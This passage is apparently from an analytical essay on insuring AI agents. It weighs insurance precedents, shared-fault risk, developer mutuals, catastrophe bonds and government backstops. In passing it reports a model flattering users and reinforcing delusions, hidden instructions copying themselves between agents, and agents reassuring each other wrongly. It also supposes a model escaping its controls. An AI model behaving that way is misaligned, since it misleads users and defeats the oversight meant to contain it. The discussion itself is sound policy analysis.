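The IIHS influences car manufacturers, which don't have to be customers of its member insurers. Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard among the customers themselves, with drivers taking less care when more of them had insurance. Car insurers may therefore have made drivers less careful even as they made cars safer. Another study followed drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still once they were monitored. An insurer that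 simply compared monitored with unmonitored drivers would have overstated the effect of monitoring, because some of the difference existed beforehand.

### Anaesthetists and nuclear plants

Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose sharply in the 1970s. In response, insurers gave the American Society of Anesthesiologists access to confidential files on settled claims. In what became the Closed Claims Project, the society studied the files to learn how patients had been harmed and recommended safer practices. Insurers gave doctors who adopted them the 15% to 25% discounts described earlier.

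Pooling the files mattered because deaths were rare. At one death per 10,000 operations, an insurer covering 100 anaesthetists, each treating 1,000 patients a year, would see about ten deaths a year, from several causes. Twenty such insurers together would see about 200, enough to notice a recurring mistake.

About one patient in 10,000 died from anaesthesia in the 1970s, and by the 1990s the rate had fallen to a tenth of that. Trout and colleagues write that experts widely regard the project and doctors' mutual insurers as a major cause of the decline. But the project began only in the mid-1980s, around the time hospitals were adopting monitors that warn when a patient is short of oxygen. Drugs and training also improved. The project probably helped the monitors spread, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. The death rates also depend on how researchers decide which deaths anaesthesia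 caused.

Trout and colleagues add that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. That share would also fall if patients made more claims for minor injuries, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if severe claims stayed at 56 while minor ones rose from 44 to 119, the severe share would drop to 32% without any patient being safer. The tenfold fall in deaths is much better evidence of improvement, though it doesn't show how much of the fall insurers caused.

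In nuclear power, the main change came after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators already had to carry liability cover under the Price-Anderson Act, but they now realised how much uninsured damage an accident could do to their own plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which accredits training, pools incident reports and sends engineers from other plants to inspect. A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, supports INPO by charging less to plants that do well. The mutual's members pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to be strict with careless members.

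American Nuclear Insurers, a separate company that sells the liability cover, has its own nuclear engineers inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Trout reports that these adjustments correlate with the government regulator's reports and with INPO's private safety index. The inspectors can evidently tell safer plants from riskier ones, which few cyber insurers have been able to do with their customers.

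Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, according to Trout. But the accident at Three Mile Island also led the government to tighten its rules and frightened every operator, so insurers, regulators and managers all changed what they did at about the same time. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare with.

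### Cyber insurance and its questionnaires

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents because software changes quickly and many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Sceptics also draw their best evidence from it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the market to a 2002 California law that made companies disclose thefts of personal data. Customers began to sue, and firms wanted cover for the lawsuits. In a 2015 survey, a breached firm's legal costs averaged $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people. So from the start, an insurer could save about as much by handling lawsuits well as by stopping hackers.

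In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, offer discounts to firms that adopted them, and update their advice every year, much faster than a government could. Schwarcz and Wolff say this mostly didn't happen.

Insurers relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, even if some old accounts still needed only a password. It could also truthfully say that it encrypted its data, even if it did so badly. Since insurers could not tell good security from bad, most set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry. A firm that spent $50,000 on better security usually paid the same premium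 as before.

Insurers also learned little from the attacks their customers suffered. In the interviews described earlier, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often discouraged written reports and that insurers almost never received them.

Trout and colleagues say that competition also weakened underwriters' ability to insist on good security in soft markets. In a soft market, insurers have plenty of money to cover new risks, so they cut prices and ask fewer questions to win customers. Heavy losses lead to a hard market, when cover is scarce and insurers can demand more.

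This can be reconciled with Ben-Shahar and Logue's expectation that competition rewards insurers that find cheap precautions, because the outcome depends on whether rival insurers price the risk correctly. Suppose a firm has expected losses of $50,000 a year, and multi-factor authentication costing $10,000 a year would cut them to $20,000. A careful insurer can require the control and charge $20,000, so the firm pays $30,000 in total. If every other insurer charges the correct $50,000 for cover without the control, the careful insurer wins the customer. But after a few years with few claims, a rival might estimate the expected loss without the control at only $25,000 and charge that. The firm would then save $5,000 by choosing the rival and skipping the control. The rival would lose an average of $25,000 a year, but neither insurer could prove that until the claims arrived.

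Such mistakes are more likely in new markets. Trout notes that insurers may underprice a new kind of cover to gain customers and collect data, planning to correct the price later.

Cyber insurers may also have had too little at stake. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance pays for 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured firm. The firm bears the other 72%, which limits moral hazard, but the insurer gains only 28 cents from each dollar of loss it prevents. They also estimate that insurance covers 1% to 10% of cyber losses across the whole economy, which is hard to believe given their claim that those losses run to tens of trillions of dollars. Worldwide cyber premiums were only about $16 billion, or 0.16% of $10 trillion.

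### The ransomware losses

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A wave of these attacks caught cyber insurers by surprise. Their loss ratios (the cost of paying and handling claims, divided by premiums earned) rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and they raised premiums steeply in response.

Schwarcz and Wolff see the increases as evidence of how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing ransomware. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on badly protected systems and gave criminals new ways to trick frightened people. He points out that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. The pandemic probably contributed, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020, and the pandemic can't explain attacks in 2019.

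Trout and colleagues also accept part of the sceptics' case. They think underwriters could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier, and reduced the surge, if reinsurers and supervisors had pressed them to set minimum requirements. Insurers roughly agreed on such requirements only after the losses, when customers had few alternatives. Many now require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack.

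This is the best evidence that cyber insurers can change their customers' behaviour. A firm that needed cover but could not get it without the extra login step had a strong reason to install it, whatever the premium. But the ransomware attacks also frightened firms into improving their security, and software suppliers began turning on the extra login step by default. To isolate the insurers' effect, researchers would have to compare how quickly insured firms and similar uninsured firms adopted it.

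The later fall in claims is even harder to credit to insurers. If the pandemic caused most of the rise, its end would explain most of the fall, leaving less for multi-factor authentication to explain. The controls may deserve more of the credit if the main cause was poor security, but then insurers had failed for years to require a well-known precaution. Either way, the episode gives little reason to think that insurance worked well as a regulator before 2020. The later results are more encouraging, at least for a control that an insurer can specify briefly and check with a scan.

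### Reading a loss ratio

Trout argues that cyber insurers have priced their risk fairly well overall. In 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, their average loss ratio in the United States was 32.4%. But he also says that insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and that a ratio below 40% suggests they are charging too much.

Some of the damage also appeared in other insurers' accounts. NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but the drug company Merck, for example, made its $1.4 billion claim under its property policies. The cyber loss ratio doesn't measure how well insurers priced losses that their cyber policies never covered.

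A low loss ratio is an even less reliable sign of safety. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 firms $100,000 each and expects to pay $60 million in claims. The table shows several ways it could change its loss ratio, assuming no other customers leave.

| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims paid | Loss ratio | Total losses of the 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $60 million | 60% | $60 million |
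| Gets firms to add effective controls | $100 million | $40 million | 40% | $40 million |
| Refuses the 200 riskiest firms | $80 million | $32 million | 40% | $60 million |
| Raises premiums by half | $150 million | $60 million | 40% | $60 million |
| Excludes ransomware | $100 million | $40 million | 40% | $60 million |
| Gets firms to add controls and passes on the savings | $67 million | $40 million | 60% | $40 million |

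Four of these changes produce the same 40% loss ratio, but only one of those four reduces the firms' losses. In the last row, the firms are a third safer but the loss ratio is unchanged. In a strongly competitive market, successful prevention therefore might not show up in the loss ratio at all.

For the same reason, differences between insurers' loss ratios don't show that the best insurers were much better at preventing attacks. Trout reports that only about 5% of the specialists that wrote the largest and most complex cyber policies in 2015–2017 had loss ratios above 100%. Even the worst-hit insurers rarely went much above 130%, four times the 2017 average, and most recovered within a year or two.

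Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. If every insurer were equally good, expected two claims a year, and lost 20% of its premiums on each, the average loss ratio would be 40%, but about one insurer in 20 would have five or more claims in a given year and a ratio of at least 100%. Most of those insurers would be back below 100% the next year. To show that some insurers prevent more attacks, a researcher would need to find that the same insurers have lower loss ratios year after year than others with similar customers, prices and exclusions.

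Both sides of the dispute can accept the cyber loss ratios. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that pricing by size and sector may keep insurers solvent, but they object that it gives firms little reason to improve. Trout concedes that the overall figures show little about how well insurers price individual firms. He replies that premiums still rise as a firm does more of a risky activity, and that an insurer can refuse cover to a firm without a basic control even when it can't work out the right discount for having one. This argument works for multi-factor authentication, but it depends on insurers knowing which controls to require.

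### Which conditions hold for AI agents

In the more successful cases, insurers or their customers shared the cost of finding out what worked, and somebody could check whether firms were doing it. The table compares these and other conditions, mostly drawn from Trout, with those in the market for AI agents.

| Condition | Where it held | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms would take too little care without insurance | Nuclear power before Three Mile Island | Likely for builders with few assets, less so for rich deployers |
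| Someone can check the precaution cheaply | Electrical products; cyber, for multi-factor authentication | Yes for payment limits and approvals, no for an agent's general reliability |
| Insurers share research or minimum requirements | Electrical products, cars, anaesthesia | Hardly at all |
| Lessons stay useful for years | Cars, anaesthesia, nuclear power | Perhaps for limits on permissions, rarely for faults in one model |
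| Preventing harm pays better than avoiding blame | Nuclear power, with its clearer liability | Varies with the law and the contract |
| Policies are large enough to justify inspections | Nuclear power | Rarely |

People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay much more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. AIUC's limit is $50 million, and most deployers would need far less. Their insurers will probably rely on standard tests and certificates, as cyber insurers relied on questionnaires.

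Trout and colleagues estimate that developers of agents take about eight months to get from designing a product to learning from its use, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. They hope this will let insurers improve safety faster. But an insurer has only months to use what it learns about a model before customers replace it. Lessons about limits on what an agent is allowed to do, such as how much it can spend without approval, should stay useful longer than lessons about which prompts confuse it.

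Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber losses are almost always deliberate, while AI can also cause harm by accident. This gives insurers an advantage with agents. Criminals look for ways around a new defence, but an accidental error, such as a refund agent misreading a fare rule, isn't an attempt to defeat the insurer's test. Schwarcz and Wolff still expect AI to change too quickly for past data to be much use, except in narrow jobs where companies have used AI for some time. An insurer that wants to show that past data can be useful should probably start with those jobs.

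However, insurance may not do much to reduce everyday mistakes. In studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it slightly. Cover for rarer and more serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appeared to reduce them. Firms already learn from the losses that frequent mistakes cause, so an insurer can add less. If the same is true of AI agents, insurance will do more to prevent an agent from deleting a database than from issuing a wrong refund.

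An insurer also can't improve the conduct of a firm it won't cover. CSIS describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" when they exclude AI instead of setting standards for it. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits, tests and reports of harm without waiting for insurers. They note that Congress didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, two decades after California's disclosure law. Trout disagrees with them about how much insurance will add to mandatory disclosure, but also wants it as a first step, because insurers need the data.

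### A trial that could settle the question

The lottery suggested earlier would show whether testing and repairing agents prevents losses, but not whether insurance does, because every firm in it already has a policy. To test insurance itself, researchers need to include firms without cover and separate the effect of cover from the effect of the insurer's checks.

They could recruit deployers that have no insurance for their agents and assign them at random to three groups:

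- The first group gets no offer of insurance.
- The second can buy subsidised cover at a flat premium, with no checks.
- The third can buy cover with the same limit and deductible and the same average subsidy, but the insurer checks controls, gives discounts for them, monitors the agent and advises the firm after a loss.

All the firms would have to run the same logging software, since logging may make staff more careful. After a year, a team that doesn't know which firms are insured would add up the cost of agents' mistakes at each firm, including harm to customers and outsiders. It would examine a random sample of each firm's tasks as well as any known incidents. Insurance claims would be the wrong measure, because uninsured firms don't make any. The team should report the harm both per firm and per task, since insured firms may use their agents more.

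If the second group causes more harm than the first, insurance has made firms careless. If the third group causes less harm than the second but no less than the first, the insurer's checks have only offset that carelessness, as Abraham and Schwarcz would expect. If the third group causes clearly less harm than the first, Ben-Shahar and Logue are right about agents, at least for this kind of firm and policy.

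Researchers should compare all the firms in each group, including those that turn down the offer of insurance, because careful firms may be more likely to accept it. This requires a larger trial. Suppose an average firm's agent makes 20 costly mistakes a year, with a standard deviation of 20 between firms. If 60% of firms accept and the insurer cuts their mistakes by 20%, the average for the whole group falls by only 12%. A trial would need about 1,100 firms per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Recording each firm's mistakes for a year beforehand could roughly halve that number, if firms with many mistakes in one year tend to have many in the next.

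A trial of this size would be expensive, and no single insurer has much reason to pay for knowledge its rivals could use. A government or a group of reinsurers would be a more likely sponsor. The trial would also miss catastrophes, which are too rare to appear in a year's data, and it couldn't include frontier developers, because there are only a handful.

Researchers could test for moral hazard more cheaply by using the spread of AI exclusions. An insurer that adopted one in January 2026 would usually add it to each policy at renewal. A firm that renewed in January would then have lost any silent coverage 11 months before a similar firm that renewed in December. If losing coverage makes firms more careful, the January firms should have added controls such as payment approvals sooner. Researchers would first have to ask the firms whether they had noticed the new clause, since a firm that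 didn't know it had lost coverage would have no reason to respond.

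## Covering losses that hit many firms at once

An insurer can pay for a disaster at one airline because its other customers pay their premiums and have no large losses that year. This stops working if the same fault affects all of its customers. Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once.

### A thousand policies and one fault

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each policyholder has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will usually be fairly close to that and will exceed $18 million in about 1% of years. If instead all of the risk comes from one fault in a model that every policyholder uses, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

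Insurers hold capital to cover losses in bad years. European rules require enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. The table applies that rule to both cases, assuming capital costs the insurer 5% a year and ignoring expenses and profit.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $19 million | $1 billion |
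| Capital needed on top of $10 million in premiums | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $450,000 | $49.5 million |
| Premium per policy | $10,450 | $59,500 |

The shared fault makes the same cover almost six times as expensive, and selling more policies doesn't reduce the capital needed per policy. That figure stays at $990,000 with 2,000 policies, whereas it falls from $9,000 to about $6,000 when the policies are independent.

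Most real pools will contain both kinds of risk. Xu and colleagues give a formula for how much uncertainty remains in a very large pool. If *q* is the yearly chance of a shared fault, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*d*², where *d* is the difference between a policy's expected loss in a year with the fault and in a year without it.

Suppose 0.9 percentage points of each firm's 1% risk come from independent accidents and 0.1 points come from a fault that hits every firm at once. The expected loss per policy is $1 million in a year with the fault and about $9,000 in any other year. The formula gives a standard deviation of about $31,000, three times the expected loss of $10,000, however many policies the insurer sells. If losses were independent, the standard deviation would be about $3,100 with 1,000 policies and $310 with 100,000.

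A fault that strikes once in 1,000 years also falls outside a one-in-200 rule, so an insurer could comply with the rule and still go bankrupt. Competition can make this worse. In the case where all the risk is shared, an insurer that doesn't know about the fault could charge $10,450, while a careful rival needs to charge $59,500. The first insurer would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, which would make it look like the better judge of risk.

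### What agents have in common

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. None of them supplies every policyholder, so the example above is too pessimistic. But if the largest provider supplied 40% of policyholders, a fault in its model could cost $400 million, about 20 times what the insurer would need to cover independent losses.

A provider can cause such a fault by deliberately changing a model without realising that the change is harmful. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had started flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. An overly agreeable model might lead refund agents at every airline that used it to approve claims they should refuse.

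Trout and colleagues point to two things that limit this risk. Providers offer several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most agent builders keep another provider's model ready as a backup. The backup helps in an outage, which is easy to notice, but it helps much less when the first model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because builders won't switch until someone notices the errors.

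A new model can also raise everyone's risk because it is highly capable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser. If attackers get similar models, an insurer could see more claims even from customers that never use such models.

Agents that use different models can still share other risks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building agents, that could have exposed customer records at every business using it. Researchers have also shown that hidden instructions can copy themselves from one agent to another, although no such attack has yet caused a major loss. Court rulings are another shared risk. The American general liability market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because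 courts unexpectedly changed who was liable for what, and an insurer can't protect itself against such changes by choosing customers with different models.

Interacting agents can also fail together when none of them is faulty. Suppose several retailers' purchasing agents notice that a part is running low and order extra. The supplier's agent raises the price, the purchasing agents take the higher price as a sign of shortage, and they order still more. Stock markets have crashed suddenly in this way when trading programs reacted to one another's sales.

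Some early evidence suggests that agents can mislead one another. In a study that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. They then treated their agreement as confirmation instead of checking, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they were watching. The scam failed, but two agents that agreed on a wrong answer could reassure each other in the same way. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study failures between agents full-time.

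### Measuring and limiting the exposure

An insurer can start by asking every applicant which models, cloud service and payment service its agent uses, and what backup it has. Asking costs almost nothing, but Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks the answers across the market. With the answers, the insurer could estimate what it would owe if, for example, the most popular model gave wrong refunds for three days. It could then stop selling policies to that model's users, or charge them more, before the total exceeded what it could pay.

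Zhu recommends a dedicated "AI aggregate", a limit on the total an insurer pays for AI losses. Without one, a single failure might trigger a customer's cyber, professional and product liability policies, each with its own limit. Zhu also recommends quota-share reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and the claims. A 50% share would cut the insurer's losses in its worst year from $1 billion to $500 million. But a reinsurer that took half of ten such pools, all dependent on the same model, would owe $5 billion in such a year. Reinsurers therefore need the same information about models as insurers do.

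The insurer's capital may also lose value just when the insurer needs it to pay claims. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500 since ChatGPT's launch. If an insurer with $1 billion in capital holds $200 million of it in AI shares and a catastrophe halves their price, it loses $100 million while claims are arriving. An insurer of AI risk should therefore keep its reserves in assets other than AI shares.

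These measures only limit or divide the financial losses. To reduce the harm itself, Trout and colleagues want "circuit breakers" that slow down or isolate large groups of agents when they behave strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Insurers would probably have to share the cost, as they did with Underwriters Laboratories. For now, insurers rely on low coverage limits and on excluding widespread failures of the underlying model.

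### The insurance frontier developers have now

The companies that train the models could owe far more than any deployer. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on 26 October. The company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports that it also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to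 humanity".

Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over risks they leave out. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus therefore don't show how likely a catastrophe is, or how much cover the company has. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence because that loss has already happened. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, and that the cost of Anthropic's directors' liability cover is rising.

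Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses. If these include its promise to defend customers accused of copyright infringement, one court ruling could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

Anthropic could cover large losses without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, enough for more than 80 such settlements. But because it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, much of that money may be spent or promised to suppliers by the time victims need it.

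There is less public information about OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though one person said the true amount was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims, possibly in a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives are already spreading as cover for physical risks at AI data centres. A captive with one owner can save money for a bad year, but it has no other owners to share the loss.

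### Layers for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. For larger ones, they propose layered coverage in which private insurers pay first, an insurer owned by the developers and a type of bond provide more money, and the government pays last.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. If they form a mutual and split every loss equally, each instead faces about a 5% chance a year of a $2 billion bill. Each developer's expected cost is $100 million a year either way, but a company is much more likely to survive the smaller bill.

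In a mutual with 1,000 members, each member would pay $10 million toward a $10 billion loss. There are too few frontier developers to spread losses that thinly. If a single cause hit all five members of a mutual at once, each would owe $10 billion, the same as without the mutual.

Trout and colleagues accept that there will be few customers and expect a mutual to depend more on preventing losses. With only five members, its engineers could inspect each one closely. Each member has $2 billion at stake in the others' safety, which gives it a reason to insist on strict inspections, as nuclear operators do with one another. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no member would fund alone.

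But nuclear plants rarely compete as directly as AI developers do. A developer may not want its rivals' engineers to see its unreleased models, so the mutual would need its own staff and strict confidentiality rules. If the law also required every developer to have cover, the established companies could keep out a new rival by refusing to insure it, so the government would need to let rejected applicants appeal.

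The mutual could also raise money by selling catastrophe bonds to investors. Suppose it sells $500 million of them. The investors' money goes into a trust, and the mutual pays them 6% a year on top of ordinary interest. If a specified catastrophe happens, the trust pays out the money to cover claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bonds end.

The money is in the trust before a catastrophe happens, so victims don't depend on companies whose shares may have just collapsed. But the protection is expensive. The mutual pays $30 million a year, and the expected payout is $5 million a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%. In cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover.

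Some scholars hope that the bonds' prices would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because developers know much more about the risk than investors do, and someone would still have to assess it before the sale. The price would also be hard to interpret. At a price of 6%, investors might think the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and want a large reward for uncertainty, or they might think it is 4% and want a smaller one. The bond's terms also have to define the catastrophe. A hurricane bond can use a measured wind speed, but there is no agreed measurement for an AI system that escapes control.

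**Government.** The attacks of 11 September 2001 show why Trout and colleagues want this last layer in place before a catastrophe. Insurers had covered terrorism without charging for it, and they quickly excluded it after the attacks. Airlines and construction companies could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so flights and large projects stopped until the government stepped in. If an AI catastrophe surprised insurers in the same way, businesses might have to switch off agents that had nothing to do with it.

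### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power has had layered accident insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Electric utilities had refused to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. At first, private insurers provided $60 million of cover and the government another $500 million. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with contributions from the operators.

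Today each large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. (Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, which matches the amounts before an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

| Harm from one accident | Private insurers pay | All operators pay | Left over |
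|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15 billion, about $158 million per reactor | $34.5 billion |

The operators pay only after an accident, so they don't have to keep $15 billion idle. But the law limits their contributions to about $25 million per reactor a year, or roughly $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. After a $50 billion accident, they would take more than six years to pay their full share, and victims could get the money sooner only if someone lent it.

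The law caps the industry's liability at the first two layers. Beyond that, Congress promises only to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but victims would depend on a vote in Congress for the remaining $34.5 billion.

Critics call this cap a subsidy because operators keep the profit from their reactors without paying for the worst accidents. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times the American limit. The subsidy is worth the harm above the cap multiplied by the chance of such an accident, which nobody knows well. A $100 billion accident would exceed the cap by about $84.5 billion. If the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth about $845,000 per reactor a year. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, it is worth about $17 million.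 Published estimates also differ widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

Trout and colleagues reply that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest profit. This reply is weak because no American accident has reached the second layer, and anyone who sells protection against a rare disaster profits until the disaster happens. Their better argument is that the system still makes operators pay for up to $15 billion of one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to watch one another.

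An AI version with five developers instead of 95 reactors would need $3 billion from each developer to match the second layer. Anthropic could pay that from cash on hand, but a smaller developer might not be able to.

Nuclear law also makes the plant's operator pay for an accident, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. Trout and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, because insurers find it easier to cover a risk when one party is clearly liable. But if the law made developers pay for every catastrophe, deployers would have less reason to keep their agents' safeguards in place. Developers would therefore need the right to recover some of the money from careless deployers.

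### Pools modelled on shipowners' clubs

Deployers could form mutuals too. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes "AI Mutual Risk Pools" for particular industries, modelled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs that British shipowners began setting up in 1855. Club members insure one another against claims for injuries, damaged cargo and pollution, and pay extra when a year's claims are high. The large clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going shipping by tonnage, and share claims above $10 million among themselves.

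Afroze argues that such pools would encourage safety and ensure victims receive compensation while ordinary insurers are excluding AI. Clinics in a pool would understand one another's work and could refuse to admit a clinic whose agent changes prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A pool would be useful for ordinary accidents, where members' losses are mostly independent.

Members of these pools may use the same model, so they are more likely to have losses at the same time than shipowners, whose ships rarely all sink in the same storm. Suppose 500 clinics split their losses equally, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Each would contribute $10,000 in an average year. If 200 of them use the same appointment agent and a fault in it costs each of them $1 million, all 500 clinics would owe $400,000 each, including the 300 that never used the agent, and many small clinics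 couldn't pay that much.

An AI pool should therefore share large claims with other pools, as the clubs do, and those pools should be in other industries and have members that use different agents. Even then, a fault in a widely used model could hit several pools at once, so they would still need reinsurance or a layer of government cover.

### Guarantees that weaken care

A government guarantee can make developers less careful. In the earlier example, a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $5 million precaution halves that chance. Suppose insurers and a mutual cover the first $10 billion and the government covers the rest for free. The precaution saves the insurers and the mutual $5 million a year, so the private side only breaks even. It also saves the government $20 million a year, but the developer gets none of that.

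The government could solve this by charging for its layer. The expected cost of $40 billion of cover is $40 million a year. If the government charged that much and halved the price for a developer that took the precaution, the precaution would cost the developer $5 million and save it $25 million. The federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after 11 September, charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to less care.

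They also argue that the government can't avoid guaranteeing these losses. After a large enough disaster, it will rescue important industries and help victims, and companies already know this. An explicit guarantee at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure and yearly contributions. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models, which no private auditor could produce.

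This is a good argument for a guarantee with a price and conditions, but not for a free one. The price would be hard to get right because the government would have to estimate a risk that has no history, while the companies it charged lobbied for a lower figure. If it charged $4 million a year for the $40 billion of cover, halving the price would save a careful developer only $2 million a year. The government also can't credibly promise never to pay more than the guaranteed amount.

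### Losses that nobody could collect

No payment could compensate people for human extinction, and no insurer would be left to make one, so insurers have no financial reason to charge for that risk, however large it is. Trout and colleagues accept that extinction is uninsurable, but argue that insurers can still cover smaller losses with the same causes and that preventing those losses may help prevent extinction. Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses applies the same idea through the courts.

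Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's model escapes its controls and does $1 billion of damage, and that one escape in 1,000 would lead to extinction. Expected insured losses are about $10 million a year, so a control that halves the chance of an escape would save the insurer about $5 million a year. The insurer will offer a discount for the control, which will also halve the chance of extinction.

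But a second control might only make it easier to stop an escaped model before it became unstoppable, without preventing escapes or reducing the first $1 billion of damage. That control could matter more for human survival, but the insurer would offer no discount for it because it wouldn't reduce claims. Weil's damages would reward the developer for it only if courts considered it when estimating how much worse a near miss could have been. Otherwise, a government would have to require the control, or the developer would have to pay for it without saving on insurance.
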